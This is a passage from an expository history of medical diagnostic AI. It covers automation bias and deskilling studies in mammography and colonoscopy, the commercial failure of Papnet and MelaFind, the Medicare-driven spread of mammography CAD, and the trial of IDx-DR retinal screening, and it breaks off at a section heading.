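Newer software marks fewer harmless places and misses fewer cancers, so radiologists have better reason to trust it. Automation bias could therefore become rarer but stronger when it occurs. Researchers have tested this with sets of cases that the AI gets wrong, much as the City group did twenty years earlier.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. They read the cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

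The readers also did better on the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%. Wrong marks would normally be expected to cause more false alarms. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests an explanation. The AI marked three places on a healthy woman's mammogram but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had recalled her without the AI, and only two did with it. A low-scoring mark may have reassured the readers much as no mark would. They may also have become stricter in general about whom to recall by the second round. The AI had left only six healthy women unmarked, too few to distinguish these explanations well.

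*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attributed the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But eye movements changed little, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed. Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 pauses of the eyes instead of 14. This alone seems unlikely to have made readers miss nearly half of the cancers they had found before. They probably looked at many of the same places and judged them differently, as the City group had suspected of some of its readers.

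Experienced readers were not immune in this study, but other experiments suggest that inexperienced ones are more vulnerable. *New research highlights the risk of automation bias in radiology* (Fischer, 2023) describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to Inside Precision Medicine, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45.5%. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the fall could reflect harder cases, but that can hardly explain why it was so much steeper for the inexperienced.

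This seems to contradict the finding that the best readers lost most from CAD, but the tasks were different. The suggested categories were complete answers that an unsure radiologist could copy. The older software left some cancers unmarked, including many that only a good reader would have found.

Showing radiologists the reasons for an AI's suggestion somewhat reduces the influence of wrong advice. In Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues' *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with AI advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Without explanations, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases with wrong advice and anchoring bias (giving too much weight to the first answer they saw) in 33.9%. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates.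 The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

Heatmaps did not remove the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that even when radiologists could see heatmaps, about one in five cases with wrong advice led to a biased decision, perhaps because the radiologists misread the patterns or put too much weight on the AI's confidence. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. The old CAD labels required the same order. Reading first may protect the initial search, but a radiologist can still abandon a correct decision after seeing the AI's output.

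### Why current AI can still help

These experiments do not show that AI makes mammography worse overall. A 2025 eye-tracking study compared 12 radiologists' readings of 150 mammograms with and without AI. Sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Reading times were nearly the same. With AI, the radiologists concentrated more on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, as the volunteers in Drew's experiment had, but their overall accuracy did not fall. The researchers still raised automation bias as a concern, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

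A week after publishing the study by Taib and colleagues, the journal *Radiology* published a prospective study of AI with 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists. The general radiologists' cancer detection rate rose to about the specialists' level, according to *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). Pesapane thinks the two results differ because of the radiologists using the AI. The mix of cases probably explains much of the difference too. Taib's test set was designed so that the AI missed 35% of the cancers. If it missed 10% in ordinary screening, the same 32-point loss on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about three points, and gains on the other 90% could easily outweigh that.

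That calculation depends on the AI still performing as well as it did when the radiologists learned to trust it. In an editorial on Taib's study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists might not notice a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. The City readers thought the failing software was more useful than before, which shows why radiologists' own impressions are not enough.

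### Losing the skill itself

The best-known evidence that doctors may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to point out adenomas in late 2021. After that, doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

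The study looked for loss of skill in the ordinary care of real patients, which no experiment on mammography readers had done. But the doctors' workload also rose, from 795 examinations to 1,382 (734 of them with AI) in a later period of the same length, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had unaided before it arrived. If the AI was helping at all, something else must have been lowering detection, whether loss of skill, workload or a change in the patients. The researchers did not assign the examinations at random, so they could not separate these causes.

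Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to having the AI, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The mammography studies show no sign of a similar loss from the older software. Half of the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD in Lehman's study used it for at least 93% of their mammograms. If using it had weakened their ability to read unaided, they should have done badly on the few mammograms they read without it. They found 89.6% of the cancers on those, slightly more than the 87.3% found across all readings without the software. But the comparison involves only about 225 cancers, and these radiologists still had some practice reading unaided, unlike radiologists who always use the software.

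## Why Papnet failed to sell and mammography software sold widely

Papnet and mammography CAD cost about the same for each extra case they found. In Sydney, rechecking 54,658 negative smears with Papnet turned up 22 women with confirmed serious precancer, or one in about 2,500. Finding each one would have cost about $45,000 at the $18 a slide that Neuromedical Systems charged American laboratories. In the sequential studies, CAD's marks led radiologists to one extra cancer in about 2,100 mammograms, which would have cost about $40,000 at the $19.13 a mammogram that Medicare paid for CAD in 2003. Both figures leave out follow-up tests. They also make the machines look better than they were, because a careful human rereader might have found some of the precancers and the next mammogram would have caught most of the cancers.

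The main difference between Papnet and mammography CAD was who paid for them. Papnet's maker went bankrupt, while CAD spread to more than nine in ten digital mammography facilities.

### What Papnet cost a laboratory

Papnet went on sale on 1 December 1995 at $18 a slide for laboratories, and the company estimated that patients would pay $35, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems' Launching Papnet Analyzer Dec. 1*. The $17 difference had to cover the laboratory's clerical work and the technologist's extra reading.

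William Tench, associate director of the laboratory at Palomar Pomerado Health System in California, told In Vivo that Papnet found missed cases but took a fair amount of time and added scanning, shipping and clerical costs. His laboratory chose AutoPap, which he said could recheck all the laboratory's negative slides at half the cost. Tench owned stock in the companies behind both systems.

Rechecking slides by hand cost much less than using Papnet. Timothy O'Leary, who led the study at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, put manual rechecking at about $3 a slide and Papnet at about $50, according to *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* (1998). A press story on the same study, reprinted in The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory managers, gave $9.38 for Papnet. The two Papnet estimates are so far apart that they probably count different things,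 but even the lower one is about three times the manual cost. CEDIT, the committee that assesses new technology for the Paris public hospitals, found Papnet six times as expensive as manual rechecking and no better at detecting precancer, and advised the hospitals against using it for this purpose (*Computer assisted analysis system for cervico-vaginal smears*, 1998).

Insurers were mostly unwilling to pay the extra cost. Some of Tench's contracts were capitated: the insurer paid a fixed sum per member however many tests the laboratory ran, so the laboratory had to cover the cost of any new test. In January 1998 automated Pap procedures got their own billing codes, and The Dark Report predicted that widespread payment would follow soon. A code lets a laboratory bill an insurer but does not oblige the insurer to pay. More than a year later NetMed, the Papnet licensee, reported that Medicare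 and most state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, still paid little or nothing. It said this was a key factor in holding back revenue.

### Selling to women

Neuromedical Systems expected trouble with insurers and tried to avoid it by selling to patients. It sent representatives to doctors' practices, printed brochures and ran a national advertising campaign. According to In Vivo, the company aimed to reach 30,000 gynaecologists and other physicians, and its chairman, Mark Rutenberg, thought women would pay the $35 themselves for a more accurate result.

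Brian Levitt, a gynaecologist in Decatur, Georgia, gave every patient a form on which to accept or refuse Papnet. He said that most were willing to pay his price of $49 and that almost all his breast cancer patients accepted. But most laboratory directors told In Vivo in 1996 that clinicians only occasionally asked about Papnet, and they thought few women had heard of it.

The advertising also hurt the company's relations with laboratories. Neuromedical Systems claimed Papnet could raise detection by up to 30%. If a laboratory finds 100 abnormal smears by hand and Papnet finds 30 more, the laboratory has missed at least 30 of 130, or 23%. The pathologist Marshall Austin thought laboratories with rigorous quality control missed 5% to 7%. The company was in effect telling women that their laboratories might miss nearly a quarter of abnormal smears, but it needed those laboratories to handle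 the test.

In February 1996 the College of American Pathologists complained to FDA that Neuromedical Systems' promotional claims were misleading. It was particularly concerned that the company was exaggerating the problem of missed smears to scare women into asking for Papnet. The college argued that women might stop having Pap smears if they came to believe the test didn't work. This was a serious objection, because most of the American women who died of cervical cancer had not had a recent smear. Laboratories also worried that they might face legal trouble for offering a service that poorer women could not afford.

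Fear of lawsuits was supposed to help Papnet's sales. In 1995 a Milwaukee laboratory, Chem-Bio, faced criminal charges because two women had developed cervical cancer and prosecutors believed it had misread their smears. Chem-Bio entered a no-contest plea and paid a $20,000 fine, and its medical director and the cytotechnologist accepted limits on their work for six years.

The machines were hard to justify as insurance against lawsuits. NeoPath's founder, Alan Nelson, said that some laboratories put their liability at $1 to $3 a slide. His own machine cost $4 to $5 a slide and Papnet cost $18, so by those estimates neither would have paid for itself even if it had prevented every lawsuit. Some lawyers also expected the machines to increase the risk of lawsuits, because the public would think that a Pap smear should never be wrong.

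By early 1998 the company had new managers, who, according to The Dark Report, acknowledged two crucial mistakes. The company had marketed to women by emphasising the dangers of the Pap smear, which had not endeared it to doctors, and it had scanned slides centrally, in Suffern, Amsterdam and Hong Kong, instead of putting machines in laboratories.

### From a $400 million valuation to bankruptcy

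Investors had been much keener than laboratories. The company's initial public offering in December 1995 raised more than $90 million, well above the $75.1 million it had planned to net. According to In Vivo, no diagnostics company had a more successful offering that year, and no rival came close to its $400 million valuation.

The three companies that won FDA approval for Pap smear products in 1995 and 1996 had these results for fiscal 1995:

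| Company and product | Price to the laboratory | Revenue | Operating expenses | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromedical Systems, Papnet | $18 a slide | $2.5 million | $31.7 million | $29.4 million |
| NeoPath, AutoPap | $4 to $5 a slide | None | $16 million | $14.4 million |
| Cytyc, ThinPrep | $8 to $10 a test kit, plus $35,000 for the processor | $4.2 million | $8 million | $5.9 million |

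Neuromedical Systems had barely begun selling Papnet in the United States, so most of its loss came from getting ready to sell. To cover expenses of $31.7 million at $18 a slide, it would have needed about 1.8 million slides a year. That was only about 3.5% of American Pap smears, but a doctor, a patient or an insurer had to ask for Papnet each time. The company also owed its licensees a share of revenue, including half the net slide revenue in NetMed's territory, which held 16.5% of the US population.

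The company's shares reached $24 in January 1996 but traded below $3 two years later. In late 1997 the company shifted its sales effort from doctors and women to laboratories, offering discounts to any that would recheck all their negative smears with Papnet. It began developing scanners that laboratories could run themselves, and decided to seek FDA approval for Papnet as a first reader, the use that could save laboratories money.

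That plan needed more time than the company had. The company expected to apply by mid-1999 and get approval by the end of the year, although FDA had taken 23 months over the same application for AutoPap. By March 1999 it was behind on its royalty payments to NetMed. On 16 March it announced that its Dutch subsidiary was insolvent and that it had stopped operating in Germany. AutoCyte and Neuromedical Systems' *Asset Purchase Agreement* (1999), under which the rival AutoCyte would buy the company's technology, is dated 25 March, and the bankruptcy announcement came the next day.

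The price was about $12 million. AutoCyte had arranged for NeoPath to pay roughly half and share the ownership, so NeoPath would partly own patents that Neuromedical Systems had accused it of infringing. NetMed shares held by outside investors were worth about $72.8 million in March 1997, according to NetMed (1997), and $1.3 million two years later.

### Why AutoPap and ThinPrep lasted longer

NeoPath had a sales force of four, which concentrated on the big laboratories. It estimated that the six largest read nearly half of the country's smears. AutoPap took over a recheck that the law already required, and nobody had to request it, so a laboratory could run it on every negative slide. SmithKline Beecham's laboratories agreed to take 12 to 15 machines in October 1995 and bought ten more in June 1997.

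AutoPap was easier to sell than Papnet but not obviously a good business. One machine could scan about 50,000 slides a year, which would bring in $225,000 at $4.50 a slide. NeoPath would have needed about 70 machines running at full capacity to cover its 1995 expenses, and by mid-1996 it had placed 18. Its customers had trouble recovering even $4.50 a slide. Tench's laboratory, for example, billed patients $20 for the AutoPap recheck and was not sure it could collect.

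ThinPrep did better than AutoPap and Papnet, although it cost a laboratory about twice as much per test as AutoPap. In 1998 In Vivo's *Progress in Cervical Cancer Screening* judged that the gamble taken by ThinPrep's maker, Cytyc, was paying off best and that the company was doing well in its efforts to secure attractive payment. It called NeoPath, which made AutoPap, "promising but not quite certain" and considered the outlook poor for Neuromedical Systems, which made Papnet.

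ThinPrep probably had an advantage partly because it replaced the ordinary smear. A laboratory could ask an insurer to pay more for one test, whereas Papnet required a second payment for a smear the laboratory had already reported as normal. ThinPrep also left the rest of the sample in a vial that could be used for other tests, which would have become more valuable as screening programmes turned to HPV testing.

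Competition between the companies made it harder for buyers to judge the products. Neuromedical Systems sued NeoPath in July 1996, alleging that NeoPath had misappropriated its technology, and NeoPath sued back in March 1997, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems v. NeoPath*. Neuromedical Systems and Cytyc each accused the other of disparaging its products, and in 1997 a Neuromedical Systems director joined a petition asking FDA to re-examine ThinPrep's approval. The companies had also designed their trials so differently that nobody could compare the results, and a director at one of the national laboratories told In Vivo that "people can't make rational decisions about these products."

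AutoCyte, which had its own method of preparing slides, agreed in 1999 to take over NeoPath. The Gray Sheet's *AutoCyte's Neopath Acquisition Combines Automated Cytology Offerings* valued the share swap at over $100 million and reported that AutoCyte hoped to win half of the American Pap smear market. The FDA approved AutoCyte's slide-preparation system that June (AutoCyte, 1999). The merged company, TriPath Imaging, could then sell a laboratory both the slides and the machine to read them. The medical supplier BD bought TriPath in 2006, and Hologic bought Cytyc the following year.

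Lew, Wilbur and Pantanowitz (2020), in *Computational Cytology*, name several factors that affected whether these systems spread, including payment, supply and demand, FDA oversight, changes to the laboratory's workflow and cytologists' apprehension. Papnet did badly on most of these, so payment was not its only problem.

### Congress sets a fee for CAD

In 2000 few facilities used mammography CAD, which was in much the same position as Papnet had been. The FDA had approved it as an addition to the normal reading, it saved no labour, and Medicare paid nothing extra for it.

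In December 2000 Congress passed the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act, and section 104 changed how Medicare paid for mammograms. HCFA's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) instructed the contractors who handled Medicare claims to add $15 to the $69.23 limit for a screening mammogram whenever a facility converted the film to a digital image and had a computer analyse it. The change took effect on 1 April 2001 and raised the payment by up to 22%. The facility received the extra money for running the analysis, whether or not the computer's marks changed any of the radiologist's decisions.

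Congress acted before Freer and Ulissey published the first large test of the ImageChecker in an ordinary clinic. *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary for the medical device industry, lists section 104 among the provisions important to the industry. This shows that manufacturers saw the value of the change, but it doesn't show whether they asked for it.

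By March 2003, the U.S. reimbursement for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography was $19.13, up 7.8% from the year before, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). The radiologist received $3.31 of this for reviewing the software's marks. The other $15.82 covered equipment and staff and went to the machine's owner.

Installing CAD could cost more than $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). At a fee of $15.82 each, a facility would recover $100,000 after about 6,300 mammograms. This would take 15 months for a facility reading 5,000 a year and about four months for a centre reading 80 a day. After that, most of the fee was profit. Papnet's $17 margin per slide was slightly larger, but a laboratory earned it only when somebody asked for the test and agreed to pay. A mammography facility could run CAD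 on every woman and bill Medicare.

One hospital user told Health Imaging that the payment for CAD was "sufficient to pay for the software" and helped with mammography's thin margins. Sellers promoted CAD on its economic advantages. The Gray Sheet's *Promotion Of CAD's Economic Advantages Critiqued In J-NCI Editorial* reports that an editorial in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* criticised this promotion and suggested that favourable payment might explain why CAD had spread so widely on inconclusive evidence.

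### How fast CAD spread

Three analyses of Medicare claims trace the rise of computer-aided detection in mammography. Joshua Fenton, who led the large mammography studies, published two of the analyses. Health Imaging covered the first in *AIM*, and The ASCO Post covered the second in *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*. The third is *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010).

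| Year | Share of Medicare screening mammograms read with CAD | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.5% or 4.8% | The ASCO Post and Health Imaging |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Health Imaging |
| 2004 | 39% | *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* |
| 2008 | 74% | *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* |
| 2009 | 79.7% | The ASCO Post |

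When the fee began, CAD had been on the market for almost three years and was used in about one in 25 Medicare mammograms. Two years later, it was used in more than one in four.

The national cost of CAD eventually passed $400 million a year. Private insurers must have paid most of that, because Medicare paid for about 5.2 million CAD examinations in 2008, which comes to under $100 million even at the 2003 fee. The $400 million is probably too low. Diana Miglioretti, who co-wrote Lehman's 2015 study, told Kaiser Permanente Washington that the estimate used Medicare's fee, by then $7, and that many private insurers paid three times as much.

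These figures leave out the tests that followed the software's marks. Fenton's team estimated that in 2009 CAD accounted for about one in six diagnostic mammograms in the Medicare population, one in 14 biopsies and one in nine DCIS diagnoses.

### The end of the separate payment

In 2007, after Fenton's first study appeared, the Oregon insurer ODS stopped paying for CAD and cited the study as its reason. Many supporters of CAD feared that other insurers would do the same, but ODS soon reversed its decision, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*.

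After their 2015 study, Lehman and colleagues wrote that the results did not support continued payment for computer-aided detection (CAD), and Fenton urged Congress in a commentary to withdraw Medicare coverage, according to The Hospitalist's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy* (2015). From January 2017, the standard billing codes for mammography included CAD whether or not a facility used it, and Medicare stopped paying for it separately.

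The effect of ending the separate payment on CAD use is hard to establish. MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017) describes telephone surveys of a random sample of 400 mammography facilities. Among those with digital machines, CAD use stayed above 90% from 2008 to 2016, but the last survey came just before the payment ended. Facilities that already had the software had little reason to remove it, since running it on a digital image takes almost no extra work.

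R2 Technology and iCAD had prepared for CAD to be sold with mammography machines, and the Gray Sheet reported that both had signed agreements with makers of imaging equipment. Hologic, which makes mammography machines, bought R2 in 2006 for about $220 million, many times what Papnet's technology sold for. iCAD had bought the businesses behind Second Look and MammoReader, and later replaced those programs with software trained on large collections of images. RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, bought iCAD in 2025 for about $100 million in shares. The first generation of CAD made money for its sellers for well over a decade, and its main owners went on to sell the next generation.

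### Other explanations for CAD's success

Digital mammography is the most plausible rival explanation. With film, somebody had to scan each one by hand before the software could analyse it, which AuntMinnie's *Effective breast CAD still harbors a few workflow caveats* reports some sites found inefficient. Digital machines removed that step. The two technologies also spread together. In a study of older women on Medicare, the share with digital screening rose from 2.0% in 2001–2002 to 29.8% in 2008–2009, and the share with CAD rose from 3.2% to 33.1%, according to The ASCO Post. (These shares are lower than those in the table, probably because the study also counted women who had no mammogram.)

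But CAD spread quickly before digital machines were common. Fenton's 2011 study included only film mammograms, and 25 of its 90 facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2006 even though the films had to be scanned. Digital machines help explain why use kept rising after that, but their spread depended partly on payment, because section 104 also set the fee for a direct digital mammogram at 150% of the usual diagnostic rate.

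Fear of lawsuits explains less of the difference in sales. Radiologists may well have worried about being sued over missed cancers, but nothing suggests that this worry grew suddenly in 2001. Pap smear laboratories had at least as much to fear, with criminal charges against one of them in the news, yet very few bought Papnet.

Radiologists may also have believed that CAD worked. The 2010 analysis of Medicare claims suggested that they had adopted it to improve cancer detection, and Freer and Ulissey reported their 20% gain in the same year that the fee began, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of this belief from that of payment. Use kept rising after Fenton's 2007 study, which favours payment as the explanation, although many radiologists thought the study flawed and could have kept using CAD in good faith.

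The use of CAD on diagnostic mammograms is stronger evidence that payment influenced adoption. A radiologist reading a diagnostic mammogram is usually investigating a symptom or a suspicious spot found in screening, and so has less need for a machine that points out overlooked places. Medicare paid extra for CAD on these examinations too, and its use on them rose from 20% in 2004 to 50% in 2008. Private offices used CAD on 81% of screening mammograms in 2008, compared with 70% in hospitals. Radiologists in private offices are more likely to own the machine and collect the larger part of the fee, so this modest difference is also consistent with payment influencing use.

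AuntMinnie's *Study* reports that Yale researchers who examined Medicare's spending on new breast imaging suggested that demand from patients and doctors also played a part. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* gives a different reason for the fee, a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms at low rates. If so, the fee could have eased the shortage only by making mammography pay better, because using CAD as labelled added to each radiologist's work.

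Insurance payments explain why facilities bought CAD better than why they kept using it. Medicare's fee for CAD fell from $19.13 to about $7 between 2003 and 2015, yet the share of digital facilities using it stayed above 90%. Private insurers still paid more than Medicare, and most facilities had already bought the software, so even a small fee was worth collecting.

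## MelaFind and autonomous retinal screening

MelaFind's history was much like Papnet's. The FDA approved it in November 2011 to help dermatologists decide which moles to biopsy. Patients had to pay for it themselves, and its maker gave up on it in 2017. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist. The evidence for IDx-DR was much better than for MelaFind, yet few American patients have had the test.

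### A trial of moles that dermatologists had already decided to remove

Surgeons can nearly always cure melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if they remove it early. But an early melanoma can look like a harmless mole, and only a biopsy can show which it is. MelaFind's hand-held camera photographed a mole at ten wavelengths, from blue to near infrared. Software then measured how disorganised the mole's structure was, and the screen showed either "positive" or "negative".

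The FDA's summary describes the main trial, which ran at seven US sites from January 2007 to July 2008 and enrolled 1,831 pigmented lesions from 1,383 patients. The protocol admitted lesions that a dermatologist wanted to biopsy or to see again in three months, but no site enrolled any of the second kind, so every lesion in the trial was one that a dermatologist had already decided to remove. Pathologists who did not know MelaFind's result examined the tissue.

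The manufacturer, MELA Sciences, had to show with 95% confidence that MelaFind detected at least 95% of melanomas, excluding those the dermatologists had already recognised as definite. It detected 112 of 114, or 98%. Under the company's statistical method, the trial would have failed with three misses instead of two.

The company also had to show that MelaFind's specificity was higher than the dermatologists'. MelaFind scored 10.6% against their 5.5%, but the comparison means very little. A dermatologist could score a correct negative only by judging that a lesion was not melanoma and removing it anyway, for example because it bothered the patient. Harmless moles that the same dermatologists had examined and left alone did not count. FDA noted in its tables that the figures do not represent true sensitivity or specificity.

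A second study gave a more useful comparison. It showed 110 dermatologists photographs and case notes for 130 of the trial's lesions, half of them melanomas, and asked which ones they would biopsy:

| | Melanomas sent for biopsy | Harmless lesions left alone |
|---|---|---|
| MelaFind | 97% | 9% |
| Average of 110 dermatologists | 72% | 51% |
| The four most cautious dermatologists | 97% | 10% |

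Four of the dermatologists matched MelaFind almost exactly by choosing to biopsy nearly every lesion. The average dermatologist missed 28% of the melanomas, but that figure overstates how often dermatologists miss them in a clinic, because the dermatologists who had seen these patients in person had biopsied all of these melanomas.

### What a positive result added

The value of MelaFind's result depends on how much it changes the chance that a lesion is dangerous. The trial's figures for melanomas and high-grade lesions (very abnormal moles that doctors usually remove as well) make this easy to work out:

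| MelaFind's result | Lesions | Melanoma or high-grade | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,479 | 173 | 11.7% |
| Negative | 160 | 3 | 1.9% |
| No reading | 155 | 29 | 18.7% |
| All lesions | 1,794 | 205 | 11.4% |

A positive MelaFind result raised the chance that a lesion was dangerous from 11.4% to 11.7%. The lesions most likely to be dangerous were those the device could not read, so a failed reading should have worried dermatologists more than a positive result.

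MelaFind's negative results were informative. If the dermatologists had cancelled the biopsy after every negative result, they would have avoided 157 unnecessary biopsies and missed three dangerous lesions, two of them melanomas. But only about one lesion in eleven got a negative result, and the label told dermatologists to decide whether to biopsy those lesions based on the rest of the clinical picture. A dermatologist who followed the label and already planned a biopsy would therefore have had little reason to cancel it, whatever the result.

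MelaFind could still help with moles that dermatologists were inclined to leave alone. The main trial included no such moles, so FDA required a study after approval. The company had to show that using the device raised dermatologists' sensitivity by more than 10%. According to a presentation recorded in FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* (2022), sensitivity rose by about 2%. Dermatologists switched from no biopsy to biopsy for 31% of the lesions with a positive result, and 7% of those extra biopsies found melanoma or a high-grade lesion. About 13 harmless lesions were therefore removed for each dangerous one. Some patients would accept that ratio, but the gain in sensitivity was far below the target.

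In a German experiment that FDA presented at the same meeting, 211 dermatologists judged 130 lesions online, and a randomly chosen group of them also saw MelaFind's results. Those who saw the results had higher sensitivity (78% versus 69.5%) but lower specificity (45.8% versus 55.9%). They chose to biopsy more melanomas and more harmless moles, but were no better at telling the two apart. A 2017 review of seven studies found that both measures improved with MelaFind, sensitivity from 70% to 88% and specificity from 52% to 58%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the German ones. Later versions of the device showed a risk score instead of a positive or negative result, which may explain some of the difference.

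### A divided panel and a narrow label

In November 2010, the FDA's advisory panel voted 10 to 6 that MelaFind was safe, 8 to 6 that it was effective, and 8 to 7, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. Members worried that doctors without training in skin cancer would use it on the wrong lesions, and that negative results would lead doctors to skip biopsies that patients needed.

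The FDA approved the device almost a year later, with a much narrower label. Only dermatologists who had completed a training programme could use it, and only on suspicious pigmented lesions that they had not already diagnosed as melanoma or likely melanoma. The label also excluded lesions on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, and any lesion with broken skin. These limits addressed the panel's fears about misuse, but they restricted the device to dermatologists, who needed it less than other doctors did.

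### Rental fees and withdrawal

When the FDA approved MelaFind, MELA Sciences (later renamed Strata Skin Sciences) planned to charge dermatologists $7,500 for the lease and training, and patients were to pay $150 (Medical Xpress, 2011). By autumn 2012 the upfront fee was $10,000, and dermatologists also bought patient cards in boxes of 50 for $2,500, or $50 a patient, according to the company's earnings call (Strata Skin Sciences, 2012).

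MELA Sciences' *Form 8-K* (2013) reported 95 installed systems, revenue of $278,461 and a net loss of $22.7 million for 2012. At $50 a patient, the company would have needed 460,000 patients to cover that year's costs of about $23 million, or about 4,800 patients per installed system. Some sites used MelaFind more than 100 times a month in 2013, but the average was much lower.

In March 2013 the company switched to charging $12.50 a lesion, which halved the average payment to about $25 a patient. It told investors that it had expected more patients as a result but did not get them (Strata Skin Sciences, 2013). Management thought the new pricing had confused customers, and one quarter is a short trial, but dermatologists who found the results useful would probably have used the machine more once it cost half as much. One dermatologist wrote in MDedge that a patient had insisted the department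 "keep up with the times" and buy one. The dermatologist pointed to an early test in which MelaFind had recommended biopsy for 44 of 47 lesions.

The company also began selling the machine outright and applied for insurance billing codes, which were due to take effect in January 2016, more than four years after approval. MELA Sciences warned in its 2014 annual report that getting insurers to pay could take several more years. In March 2017 the company wrote to the 90 American owners to say that support would end on 30 September, and offered them its remaining spare parts. Strata Skin Sciences' 2016 annual report attributed this to too little acceptance by dermatologists. According to the review *Multispectral Imaging for Skin Diseases Assessment* (2023), MelaFind's many false positives had made clinical use unsustainable.

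Unlike Papnet, MelaFind gave its users almost no information when the result was positive, so insurance payments might have increased sales without making the machines more useful.

FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) eased the rules for devices of this type by moving them from class III to class II, although most members of the 2022 panel had wanted more evidence from real-world use first. In response to the panel, FDA required data collected after sale, unless it decides that the evidence from before sale makes them unnecessary. In 2020, it had refused to include such a requirement in its order on mammography software.

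### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment prevents much of the blindness it causes, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), the maker of IDx-DR, wanted family doctors' clinics to do the exam during an ordinary visit.

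To screen a patient with IDx-DR, a clinic assistant takes two photographs of each eye. One program checks their quality and, if necessary, prompts the assistant to retake them or use drops to widen the pupils. A second program looks for typical signs of damage, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Within seconds it reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and so needs to see an eye specialist. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that do not need the controls of class III. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images.

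*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of IDx-DR in 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned the retina's thickness. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded those photographs without knowing IDx-DR's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and held the results until the end.

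Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 173 of them and gave a correct negative result to 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The company's targets were 85% and 82.5%, but the formal test was only whether the results beat 75% and 77.5%. Most of the missed cases were less severe, and IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

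The photographs of another 33 people were too poor for the software to give a result, and ten of those people had more than mild retinopathy. Counting all ten as missed lowers sensitivity to 83%. If clinics refer everyone whose photographs fail, sensitivity rises to 88%. Clinic policy on failed photographs therefore matters about as much as a modest improvement in the software.

### Why this evidence was closer to real use

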